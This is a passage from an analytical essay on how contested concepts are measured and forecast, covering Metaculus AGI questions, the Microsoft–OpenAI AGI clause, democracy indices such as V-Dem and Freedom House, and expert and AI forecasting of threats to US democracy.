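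Whether the model car belongs in the question depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and much of that work is physical. Someone who thinks of AGI as a mind without a body would say the test adds a requirement that isn't part of the concept. When the question opened, it also seemed unlikely that one system would both chat and use a screwdriver. Testing for this is now normal. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. The benchmark doesn't include a model Ferrari, but the question allows "a sufficiently similar demonstration".

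### Have systems passed three of the four?

By early 2026 commentators were treating the weak question as nearly finished. In February, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) repeated a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

These are three different models, and the question requires a single one. That may not matter much, because later models can usually do what earlier ones did. The detailed criteria are a bigger problem. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas, but only about 78% on Winogrande, a harder set that the criteria give as an example of a robust version. For the SAT, the training data of a model trained on much of the web almost certainly includes more than ten exams, and outsiders can't inspect the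 data to check. A strict resolver could reject both passes, even though nobody seriously doubts that the models of 2026 can do school mathematics.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which tested OpenAI's computer-using agent on games, said that the question "seems resolved in spirit" since the advances of 2020 and remained open because of Montezuma's Revenge. But the same tests found that the agent struggled with spatial relationships, so the game may still have been difficult for AI agents at that point, as well as neglected.

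### How the forecasts moved

The weak question's median has moved a long way in both directions. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported it at January 2026, about 25 years sooner than in early 2020. It later moved back. Saved copies of the two questions give these medians:

| Date of copy | Weak question | Months ahead | Strong question | Copy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | 21 | | Metaculus |
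| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | 20 | | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 20, 2026 | April 11, 2028 | 25 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July or October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 to 13 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

Both questions were still open in the latest copy, whose date is uncertain. A quarter of the weak question's probability lay before September 23, 2026. If the copy is from July, the community was forecasting that a system might pass within two months. If it is from October, much of the community's probability was on dates that had already passed, presumably because some people hadn't updated their forecasts.

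The weak question looks stranger over a longer period. According to Hadshar, its median was 2028 on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was 2028 again in June 2026. Over the same nearly four years of rapid progress, the median for the strong question, which sets a harder milestone, moved from 2040 to 2033.

### Does one test now govern the forecast?

Suppose that a system satisfies test *i* at time *T*ᵢ, and that someone needs a further time *D* to run all the tests on one system and publish the results. The question then resolves at about

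*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄) + *D*.

If models have passed the first three tests, the date depends only on the game and on *D*. Some of the tournament's teams anticipated this in 2022. Hadshar quotes one that thought probably nobody would aim for exactly these four abilities, so proving that a system could win Montezuma's Revenge "might not be top priority". Another warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game.

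The medians from October 2025 to June 2026 fit this explanation, because they stayed about two years ahead as eight months passed. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they were waiting for someone to bother and thought the chance of that was about the same every month. At a constant rate λ, the probability of still waiting after time *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*), and the median stays (ln 2)/λ from now however long people have already waited. A median of 24 months corresponds to a 29% chance per year.

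A constant rate doesn't fit the forecasts perfectly. With that median, it would put the quartiles at about 10 and 48 months, but Metaculus's were at about 5 and 69 in June 2026. Apparently some forecasters thought a demonstration was imminent and others thought nobody would try for years. The latest copy fits less well. After June, the weak question's median moved nearly ten months earlier and the strong question's about 27, so general news about AI was still moving both. Better models could bring the weak date closer even if nobody cares about the game, because a capable agent would make the demonstration easy for any hobbyist.

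Metaculus also has a separate question about the game, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). It requires learning the game in under 30 minutes, a far tighter limit than the weak question's 100 hours. On August 31, 2025, its median was February 28, 2026, nearly 14 months before the weak question's median that day. If only the game's difficulty mattered, the weak question should have had the earlier date.

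This comparison is imperfect because the game question had only 61 forecasters, against 1,674 for the other, and a quarter of its probability lay on dates more than five months in the past. A specialist program might also satisfy the game question, while the weak question needs the same system to converse and do mathematics. Still, the comparison suggests that the game's difficulty is only part of the explanation. Forecasters also have to consider whether anyone will run all the tests on one system, and whether Metaculus will enforce the awkward wording about SAT exams.

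### Are these forecasts about AGI?

One argument against reading them that way is that a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs. A summary on Longterm Wiki raises this objection to the strong question because none of its tests requires a system to work independently for long. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable calling the system that passes the tests AGI. Very few people have traded in this market, so the number deserves little weight.

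The tournament provides better evidence, because its organisers used more than one definition. The superforecasters' median date for a system passing the four tests was 2060. In a survey after the tournament they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. If one person held both views, then

P(AGI by 2070 | tests passed by 2070) ≤ 0.13 / 0.50 = 0.26.

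This person would expect AI to pass the tests well before AGI in the economic sense arrives. The experts' answers have the same pattern, with a median of 2046 for the tests and a 25% chance of AGI by 2070. The calculation is rough because only some respondents had forecast the test question, nobody had an incentive to answer the survey carefully, and ChatGPT came out while the survey was running. But those problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of this size.

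Metaculus's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the ordinary meanings of "general" and "superintelligent". In the latest copy, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weak AGI by a median of 28 months. Counting from the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, about ten months before the median for "general" AI. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and different people answered the questions. Even so, superintelligence before general intelligence makes little sense unless "general" means meeting a list of criteria that includes assembling a model car.

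Defenders of the questions can reasonably reply that no single test has to resemble AGI, because one system passing several unrelated tests is evidence of generality. Suppose a system without general ability has a 10% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, and a general system has an 80% chance of passing all four. The first system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four, so the general system is 8,000 times as likely to do so.

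This reply is weaker if the tests are related. Language models learned conversation, pronouns and school mathematics largely from the same training on text. If passing one of those tests means passing all three, a narrow system's chance of passing every test rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a general system is only 80 times likelier to pass them all. That is still strong evidence, but most of it now depends on the game, the one test that reading doesn't obviously prepare a model for. Commentators who want to waive the game would therefore remove the most informative test. A walkthrough in the training data also makes the game less informative, because the model could then prepare for it by reading, as it did for the other tests.

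The reply also works only when a system passes, which would be strong evidence about that system. The lack of a pass is weak evidence that general AI doesn't exist, since such a system might exist for years without anyone having it play an old Atari game for the record. In the terms of Dafoe's test for indicators, P(*Y* | *E*) may be far below 1. A government that took the median of September 2027 as the earliest likely date for general AI would be wrongly assuming that general AI can't exist before a system passes.

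### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same drafting problem in their 2019 contract, with far more money at stake. The contract, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The definition, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, is a systematized concept with no indicator, because it doesn't specify which humans count, what share of work is "most", or how to measure either.

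Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report in The Information about a later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies reportedly agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A narrow product could reach the figure if it had enough customers, while a general system sold at cost would not. Applying the criterion would still require judgment, because it concerned the systems' ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned.

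On October 28, 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Under the new terms, which Microsoft (2025) published, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Previously OpenAI alone would have made that decision, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, and the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. Several terms depended on the result:

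- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 in either case, including models made after AGI.

The panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. A forecast of its verdict therefore has two parts:

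P(panel verifies AGI) = P(OpenAI declares AGI) × P(panel agrees | OpenAI declares AGI).

The first part, OpenAI's declaration, depends on the company's interests as much as on its technology. OpenAI had a financial reason to make the declaration, because verification would have ended its payments to Microsoft, although those already due would have continued for longer. Meanwhile, the companies' executives were playing down the term. The Decoder noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before signing a deal that depended on it.

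On February 27, 2026, a joint statement on Microsoft's site confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft's April 27 announcement, OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, also read the new wording as ending the "until AGI" condition. That is clearly right for the revenue share, but the announcement does not mention the confidential research methods, so the panel could in principle still have a role there.

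In October 2025, a question on whether the panel would verify AGI before 2031 would have looked excellent, because it relied on a formal decision by a named body with a large sum of money at stake. On April 27 its probability would have fallen close to zero, although nothing had happened to the technology that day. Anyone tracking the question as a measure of AI progress would have seen a collapse that did not reflect any technical change.

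Brockman made his remark about Astra after the payments had stopped depending on AGI. Under the October terms, lawyers might have had to consider whether it counted as a declaration. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question No. If a question about Astra had used the same wording, the resolver would have had to decide whether Brockman's "I think it might be about this model" was a claim.

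## What democracy indices show about measuring a contested concept

Political scientists have scored countries on democracy for more than half a century, while people have written forecasting questions about AGI for only a few years. Several teams have scored the same countries in the same years by different methods, so we can see how much the method changes the score. Political scientists have also argued at length over whether scores fell for a decade because the countries changed or because the raters did.

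### Three ways to score a country

Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub, Fernando Limongi and Adam Przeworski wanted a classification that any careful researcher could repeat. In *Classifying Political Regimes* (1996) they sorted countries into democracies and dictatorships using observable facts. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), summarise the method as four conditions for a democracy:

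- Voters elect the legislature.
- Voters elect the executive, directly or indirectly.
- More than one party competes.
- A ruling party has lost an election and left office.

The last condition, the *alternation rule*, causes the most trouble. Some rulers hold elections only because they are sure to win, and an outsider can't tell whether a party that has never lost would accept defeat. The Botswana Democratic Party won every national election after independence in 1966, mostly in contests that observers thought fair, and the rule classified Botswana as a dictatorship. Alvarez and his co-authors knew this might be a mistake, but they preferred wrongly excluding a democracy to wrongly including a dictatorship. In early 2024, Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* still named the party as an example of a long-lived autocratic ruling party. That October the party lost an election,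 and the president conceded within days.

The rule also applies retroactively. Once a ruling party loses an election and leaves office, researchers reclassify the earlier years in which the same electoral rules applied. Botswana's 2024 election can therefore change whether the country counts as a democracy in 1990. Historical research can accommodate such revisions, but a forecasting platform that had resolved the question as No in 1990 would have scored every forecast against the wrong answer.

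Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries in its yearly *Freedom in the World* report using a checklist of ten questions on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties, each worth up to four points, for a maximum of 100. The ratings draw on local experts' views, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and analysts meet to agree on the scores. The totals determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A point lost because nobody freely elected the head of government counts the same as one lost because people can't easily own property or run a business.

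The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, divides the work of measuring democracy among more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. They rate specific matters, such as media censorship or violence at elections, rather than how democratic a country is overall. Usually five or more experts rate each indicator for each country. Research assistants fill in the more factual items, such as the largest party's share of seats. V-Dem's statisticians then combine the experts' ratings.

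### How V-Dem combines its experts' ratings

V-Dem asks experts to rate whether a national election was free and fair, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("yes"). Two experts who agree about what happened may still choose different numbers, because one needs more evidence of fairness before giving a 3. V-Dem uses a measurement model to try to separate these differences in standards from differences between countries.

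The model treats the country as having a true level *z* on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Expert *r* perceives *z* with some random error, whose standard deviation is σ*ᵣ*. A reliable expert has a small σ*ᵣ*. Each expert also has four personal thresholds, τ*ᵣ*₁ to τ*ᵣ*₄, which divide the scale into the five possible ratings. The chance that expert *r* gives rating *k* is then

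P(rating = *k*) = Φ((τ*ᵣ*,ₖ₊₁ − *z*) / σ*ᵣ*) − Φ((τ*ᵣ*,ₖ − *z*) / σ*ᵣ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the scale has no limit below the 0 rating or above the 4 rating.

Suppose a lenient coder has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.3 and 1.5, while a strict coder has them at −1.0, 0.0, 0.8 and 2.0. Both watch the same election and correctly perceive its true level, 0.5. The lenient coder rates it 3, because 0.5 lies between her third and fourth thresholds, while the strict coder rates it 2, because 0.5 lies between his second and third.

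Anyone who knows the thresholds can combine these ratings. The lenient coder's 3 means that she perceived a level between 0.3 and 1.5, and the strict coder's 2 means that he perceived one between 0.0 and 0.8. If neither made an error, the level must be between 0.3 and 0.8. The apparent disagreement actually narrows the estimate. With some random error (σ = 0.5 for both), the two ratings still point to roughly the same place:

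| True level | Chance that the lenient coder gives 3 | Chance that the strict coder gives 2 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 8% | 4% |

A simple average of the raw ratings would be 2.5. If another strict coder replaced the lenient one, the average would fall to 2 without any change in the country.

V-Dem has to estimate the thresholds together with the true levels and the experts' reliability. Ratings of a single country aren't enough for this, because a strict expert rating a fairly democratic country may give the same scores as a lenient expert rating a less democratic one. V-Dem therefore also asks experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same text, so consistent differences in the ratings reveal differences in standards. Some experts also rate several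 real countries, which helps put the ratings on a common scale.

The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. It produces a best estimate for each country and year, with an interval that is generally wider when the experts disagree more. The model has to adjust for substantial disagreement. Little and Meng calculated that the standard deviation among experts answering the same question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one point on a scale from 0 to 4.

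### Adding or multiplying the parts

In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen divided building an index into three tasks. *Conceptualization* means choosing the attributes of democracy and working out how they relate, without counting one attribute twice or mixing two together. *Measurement* means choosing indicators for each attribute and scoring them. *Aggregation* means combining the scores, and they wanted the formula to follow from the concept. They criticised Freedom House for not clearly specifying its concept, using redundant indicators and adding up points without justification. They rated the four-condition classification more highly, although it covers only a narrow, electoral idea of democracy.

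The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented countries with scores from 0 to 1 on two components:

| | Clean elections | Free expression | Average | Product | Mean of average and product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Country B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Country A is ahead if good elections can make up for censorship. If democracy needs both good elections and free expression, the component scores are multiplied, so a low score on either pulls down the result and Country B is ahead. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines five components (suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression) by taking the mean of an additive and a multiplicative version. Averaging the two versions puts the two invented countries almost level.

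Joining criteria with "and" is an extreme form of multiplication. The weaker Metaculus question on AGI requires one system to pass four tests, so a system that passes three gets the same result as one that passes none. An additive rule would give the system that passes three tests three quarters of the points. Multiplication makes sense if playing Montezuma's Revenge, one of the four tests, is necessary for general intelligence, but a writer who treats the game as only one piece of evidence should prefer adding.

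Measured changes in global democracy also depend on how countries are weighted. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), uses the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive to the electoral components. The world average has fallen by 10% since 2012, to its 1995 level, if countries count equally, and by 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level, if they are weighted by population. Both averages use the same expert ratings. A question on whether "global democracy" will decline therefore needs to specify the weighting as well as the index.

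### Did democracy decline, or did the raters change?

Little and Meng looked for evidence of democratic decline in facts that take little judgment to establish. They call an indicator objective if qualified experts with the necessary information would all reach the same answer. They focused on elections, reasoning that leaders who undermine democracy mainly want to stay in power.

Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the past decade. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote or seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached a term limit and 60 of them made a serious attempt to evade it, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists from about 2000 onwards, while murders of journalists fell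 after about 2008. Little and Meng's index, which averages twelve indicators and excludes those on journalists, kept rising slowly after 2000 while V-Dem's and Freedom House's averages dipped.

One explanation they propose is that the experts became harsher. News coverage of democratic decline grew rapidly in the 2010s, and experts who read it may have started to judge the same conduct more severely or to notice more of it. In the simplest version of their model, all experts share a bias, and

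change in the average score = real change + change in the shared bias.

V-Dem's adjustment corrects for some coders being stricter than others, but not for all of them becoming stricter together. Suppose the two coders in the earlier example both raise all their thresholds by 0.6 over ten years, while the country stays at 0.5. The lenient coder's rating falls from 3 to 2 and the strict coder's from 2 to 1. A statistician who still uses the coders' old thresholds, and assumes they make no errors, will conclude that the country has fallen from between 0.3 and 0.8 to between −0.5 and 0.0. The false decline will look more convincing because both coders' ratings show it.

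Knutsen and colleagues, most of whom help run V-Dem, accept that their model probably couldn't correct for experts who all became stricter in the same years. They doubt that this happened on a large scale and offer several tests.

The decline in democracy scores varied across countries and indicators. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries had a clear fall in the Electoral Democracy Index and 11 had a clear rise, while more than 100 had no clear change. Indicators of censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, and election indicators such as vote buying fell least. This is good evidence against a bias that lowers every score equally, as a general mood might. It is weaker evidence against a bias that mainly affects subjects in the news, since newspapers give attacks on the press a lot of attention.

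V-Dem's experts can also revise their old ratings when they submit new ones, so an expert who had grown gloomier might lower earlier ratings that now seemed too generous. Knutsen and colleagues compared the data released in 2019 and 2023 and found that under 1.4% had changed, with no consistent move towards pessimism. But revising old answers takes effort and means admitting a mistake, so an expert could easily apply a new standard to new years and leave the old ratings alone. This would produce the false decline that Little and Meng describe.

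Another test measured how much one-year changes in scores varied across countries. A shared shift in mood should make scores move together, but recent changes were, if anything, more varied than past ones. The test would detect a sudden shift better than a slow one, because a small bias added each year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary annual changes.

Knutsen and colleagues also dispute that objective indicators are safer. They imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if its official name contains the word "democratic". The rule would be perfectly reliable, since every coder would get the same answers, but its validity would be very poor because it would count North Korea as a democracy. Supposedly factual data also involve judgment. In a well-known database on elections, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, and on only 58% for the indicator with the least agreement.

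Objective indicators can also lose validity as people adapt to them. Researchers have looked for fraud in the digits of official vote counts, on the theory that officials who invent numbers choose some digits too often. Once researchers published the method, dishonest officials could learn to randomise the digits. Modern autocrats similarly avoid stuffing ballot boxes when they can pressure a television station instead.

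Little and Meng's index gives odd results for some individual countries. It scored China as a perfect democracy from 1982 to 2017 because most of its indicators had no data for China, and the remaining ones covered suffrage, term limits, and rules for the succession and dismissal of leaders, all of which China had on paper. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng replied that they had built the index to summarise world trends and had warned readers not to use it to score single countries. That is a fair defence of their stated purpose, but a world average made from such scores also needs more care.

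In their reply, they also ask why, if leaders have been weakening courts and the press to keep power, those leaders aren't keeping it for longer. The tests don't answer this. Voters may be punishing the leaders, or the effects may take more than a decade to show. Someone who defines democracy as more than elections can also answer that censorship itself makes a country less democratic, even if the government later loses power. Gorokhovskaia (2024) made a similar argument for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, pointing to the civil liberties that Freedom House's ratings include and Little and Meng's indicators mostly leave out.

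*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise. It used observable facts to predict the scores of three existing indices, then checked whether the predicted scores declined. The predicted scores did decline, but later and less steeply than some of the original scores, and Freedom House's recent ratings fitted the observable facts particularly badly. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) looked for bias in 19 waves of an expert survey on American democracy and found none.

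### An experiment on the raters

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the pessimism theory on V-Dem's coders. Roughly 20% of the experts who worked on the 2024 update (334 people) agreed to take an extra survey. Of these, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they knew best.

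The researchers randomly varied the order of the questions to find out whether one view caused the other. About half of the experts had to think about global democracy before they rated the trend in their own country. They also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which were chosen for having no obvious connection with democracy. The scale ran from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

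| Trend in the expert's country | Local questions first | Global democracy first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the state of the world made the experts gloomier about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy. The researchers conclude that experts can keep local and global trends apart within their own field. That may be right, but the interval for democracy includes a fall of 0.11, which would matter in an index where typical changes are small. A reminder at the start of a survey is also a weak treatment for people who have been reading about democratic decline for ten years. Because the experiment measures only the reminder's effect, it can't show whether the experts' standards already differed from those of 2012.

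The same team compared the experts' opinions with their V-Dem ratings. Experts' views about their own country predicted changes in the liberal democracy ratings better than their views about the world did, with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.09. This is consistent with experts mostly reporting what they know, although the smaller coefficient isn't zero.

The evidence supports a modest global decline in democracy, concentrated in freedoms that are hard to count, though some of the measured decline may come from stricter raters. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), the philosopher Sharon Crasnow argues for judging measures of democracy by a standard she calls "coherence objectivity". She thinks it suits such concepts better than the idea of objectivity implicit in Little and Meng's work.

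### How V-Dem rated the United States in 2026

The dispute over world averages involves small changes, but V-Dem recorded a large one for the United States. Its Liberal Democracy Index for the country fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall anywhere that year. Nord and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that V-Dem now classifies the country as an electoral democracy, which means that its elections still qualify as democratic but its checks on power no longer meet the standard for a liberal democracy.

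The report calls the speed of the dismantling of American democracy "unprecedented in modern history". According to a statement from V-Dem's steering committee, the one-year fall in the US score was by far the largest in the country's history, but 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 showed a larger fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

The index that focuses more on elections fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, partly because experts rate election-specific indicators only in election years. The 2025 scores for those indicators still describe the 2024 election, and V-Dem's committee notes that this limits how far the index can fall between elections. The stable election scores therefore can't show that experts were judging each indicator separately rather than being pessimistic about everything. The indicators on freedom of association,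 which also barely moved, are better evidence that they were.

Forecasters of the next release need to know this calendar. The November 2026 midterm elections give experts new evidence for scoring the election indicators, so the electoral index can now move more freely in either direction. Question writers should also specify which release counts, because V-Dem recalculates all past scores every year.

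V-Dem's 68% interval for the United States' 2025 liberal democracy score runs from 0.51 to 0.62. A question asking whether the score was below 0.60 would resolve Yes on the best estimate. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, there is about a 30% chance that the true level was above 0.60, but forecasts would be scored as though that chance were zero. The interval reflects only the kinds of error included in V-Dem's model, so it would not widen if the experts' standards all rose together.

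### Experts who rate democracy and forecast it

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asks experts both to rate its current state and to predict future events, so readers can check some of their judgments against what happens. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey of 568 political scientists. On average, they rated US democracy at 60 out of 100, up from 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 from before Donald Trump returned to office.

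To make the number easier to interpret, the group compares it with experts' ratings of other countries, including 60 for Mexico and 88 for Canada. Experts have also rated hypothetical countries, much as V-Dem's experts rate vignettes, and gave an illiberal democracy 47 and a strong one 93. An average of 60 still hides disagreement. When asked to choose a description, 55% of the experts chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks. The experts follow the same news for a living, so more information is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

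The experts' forecasts have been too pessimistic. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 events from earlier surveys that would clearly have been bad for democracy, such as deadly violence over election results. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%. Experts who rated American democracy lowest were also the most pessimistic forecasters and among the least accurate. Specialists in American politics did best, but still overestimated the risk by almost 20 percentage points.

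Little, who began the backsliding dispute, acknowledges that this result gives some support to both sides. It shows that pessimism goes with low ratings of democracy, as his theory requires, but that people with closer knowledge are less affected, as Knutsen and colleagues argued. It can't show whether the pessimism has grown, because each survey asked about different events.

To correct for pessimism, Little fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' median forecasts to how often such events occurred. Bright Line Watch uses a similar curve to adjust new forecasts. In late 2024, for example, the experts gave a 70% chance that Trump would create a board to review and remove generals, which was adjusted to 41%. A 50% forecast that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed became 14%. Very high forecasts hardly changed, because most events that the experts considered almost certain did happen.

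The table shows the mean squared error, which is the Brier score averaged over events:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 |

Someone who knew only that 22% of the events would happen, and forecast 22% for each, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The uncorrected median did no better than that. The corrected median did much better, so the experts did know which events were more likely than others, and their main error was that their forecasts were too high overall. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Little appears to have fitted the correction curve to the same events he tested it on. The correction also assumes that the future resembles the past, so if bad events become more common, it will lower forecasts that were right.

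### What went wrong when AI forecasters read the criteria

In December 2025 Bright Line Watch started a tournament on Metaculus with 39 questions about specific threats to American democracy. Forecasters answer each question for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028, and the questions together form an index. In summer 2026 the group compared the Metaculus community's forecasts with those of three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) that had all placed in or near the top ten in recent Metaculus tournaments.

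The community's forecasts and the median AI forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 for events in 2027–2028, but only 0.30 for events in 2025–2026. Bright Line Watch attributes many of the discrepancies to different views on whether something that had already happened met the criteria. Such differences couldn't affect the 2027–2028 forecasts, because none of those events had happened yet. The comparison overstates the effect somewhat, since the later set includes questions that had already resolved Yes once and were obviously likely. Without those questions, the correlation for 2027–2028 was 0.65, still about twice the figure for 2025–2026. The forecasts were also made on different dates, between mid-June and mid-August.

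Several cases show what the AI systems had found:

| Question for 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a senior military leader join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post? | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved Yes |
| Will a cabinet agency give a firm a $100 million benefit after it spends $1 million on a group linked to the president? | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved Yes |
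| Will any state lose its existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics? | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Left open |

Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had announced a run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty, and this counted under the question's fine print. Preseen and FutureSearch noticed, but the crowd and the people running the question had not. On the benefit to a firm, FutureSearch pointed to a government contract with GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political committee supporting Trump. In both cases, the forecasters at 7% and 13% were predicting something that had already happened.

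The AI systems weren't always right about the criteria. Bright Line Watch found the systems' evidence on the state laws insufficient and didn't recommend a resolution. On a question about approvals of large mergers after political spending, cases that Preseen and FutureSearch cited led Metaculus to discover that the criteria misdescribed the roles of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and required information that isn't public. Metaculus annulled the question. It also mistakenly resolved a question on the deployment of troops to American cities as Yes, then annulled and relaunched it.

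Specialists in measuring democracy wrote these questions carefully, on a platform with experienced moderators, yet two qualifying events went unnoticed and one question could not be answered. An easy check would be to have several AI systems search for qualifying events before a question opens and at intervals afterwards. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also still shows the annulled questions and their forecasts, so readers can see which questions were dropped.

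### What AI governance can borrow

A panel that has to decide whether a company "paused for safety" could use anchoring vignettes. Before the question opened, each member would judge perhaps twenty invented cases, such as a one-hour stop after a false alarm, a two-week halt to one training run, and a cancelled release. Publishing the answers would show forecasters what each member counts as a pause for safety. A panel that served for several years could judge the same cases again each year. If members' answers changed, that would be direct evidence that their standards had shifted, which is missing from the dispute over democratic backsliding.

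Question writers can also borrow V-Dem's practice of asking experts narrow questions. They could have experts separately rate how much work a company stopped, for how long, and how far safety was the reason. The writer would then have to decide whether to add or multiply these ratings. Multiplying seems right for a safety pause, because a company that stopped all work for a year just to save money should score zero.

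V-Dem's statistical adjustment is much harder to copy because it relies on thousands of experts having rated many countries and years. A three-person panel deciding one yes-or-no question supplies only three votes, but the adjustment would have to estimate at least six unknowns: a threshold and a level of reliability for each member. Vignettes would help, but they can't supply more real cases, and 2026 produced only three well-documented ones. There is also no long series against which to judge whether AI pauses are becoming more common.

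AI has no established group of trained coders either. V-Dem can usually find several scholars who know a country's courts or parties and don't work for its government. But many of the people who best understand a training pause work for the company concerned, for a competitor or for an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. They also tend to read the same posts and papers, so they may share biases that comparing their answers can't reveal.

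Bright Line Watch could measure its experts' pessimism because 69 of the events they had forecast had clear outcomes. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, subject experts also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters did. There are no comparable outcomes from which to draw a curve for adjusting the AI experts' forecasts downward. Using the curve for American democracy would require assuming that two different groups of experts, forecasting very different events, are wrong by the same amount.

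## Who decides the outcome, and how much freedom they have

V-Dem combines ratings from several experts, so one unusually strict expert moves a country's score only slightly. Most forecasting questions have a single resolver and only two possible answers, so a strict resolver can turn a Yes into a No if the criteria allow either answer.

### Discretion, error and bad faith

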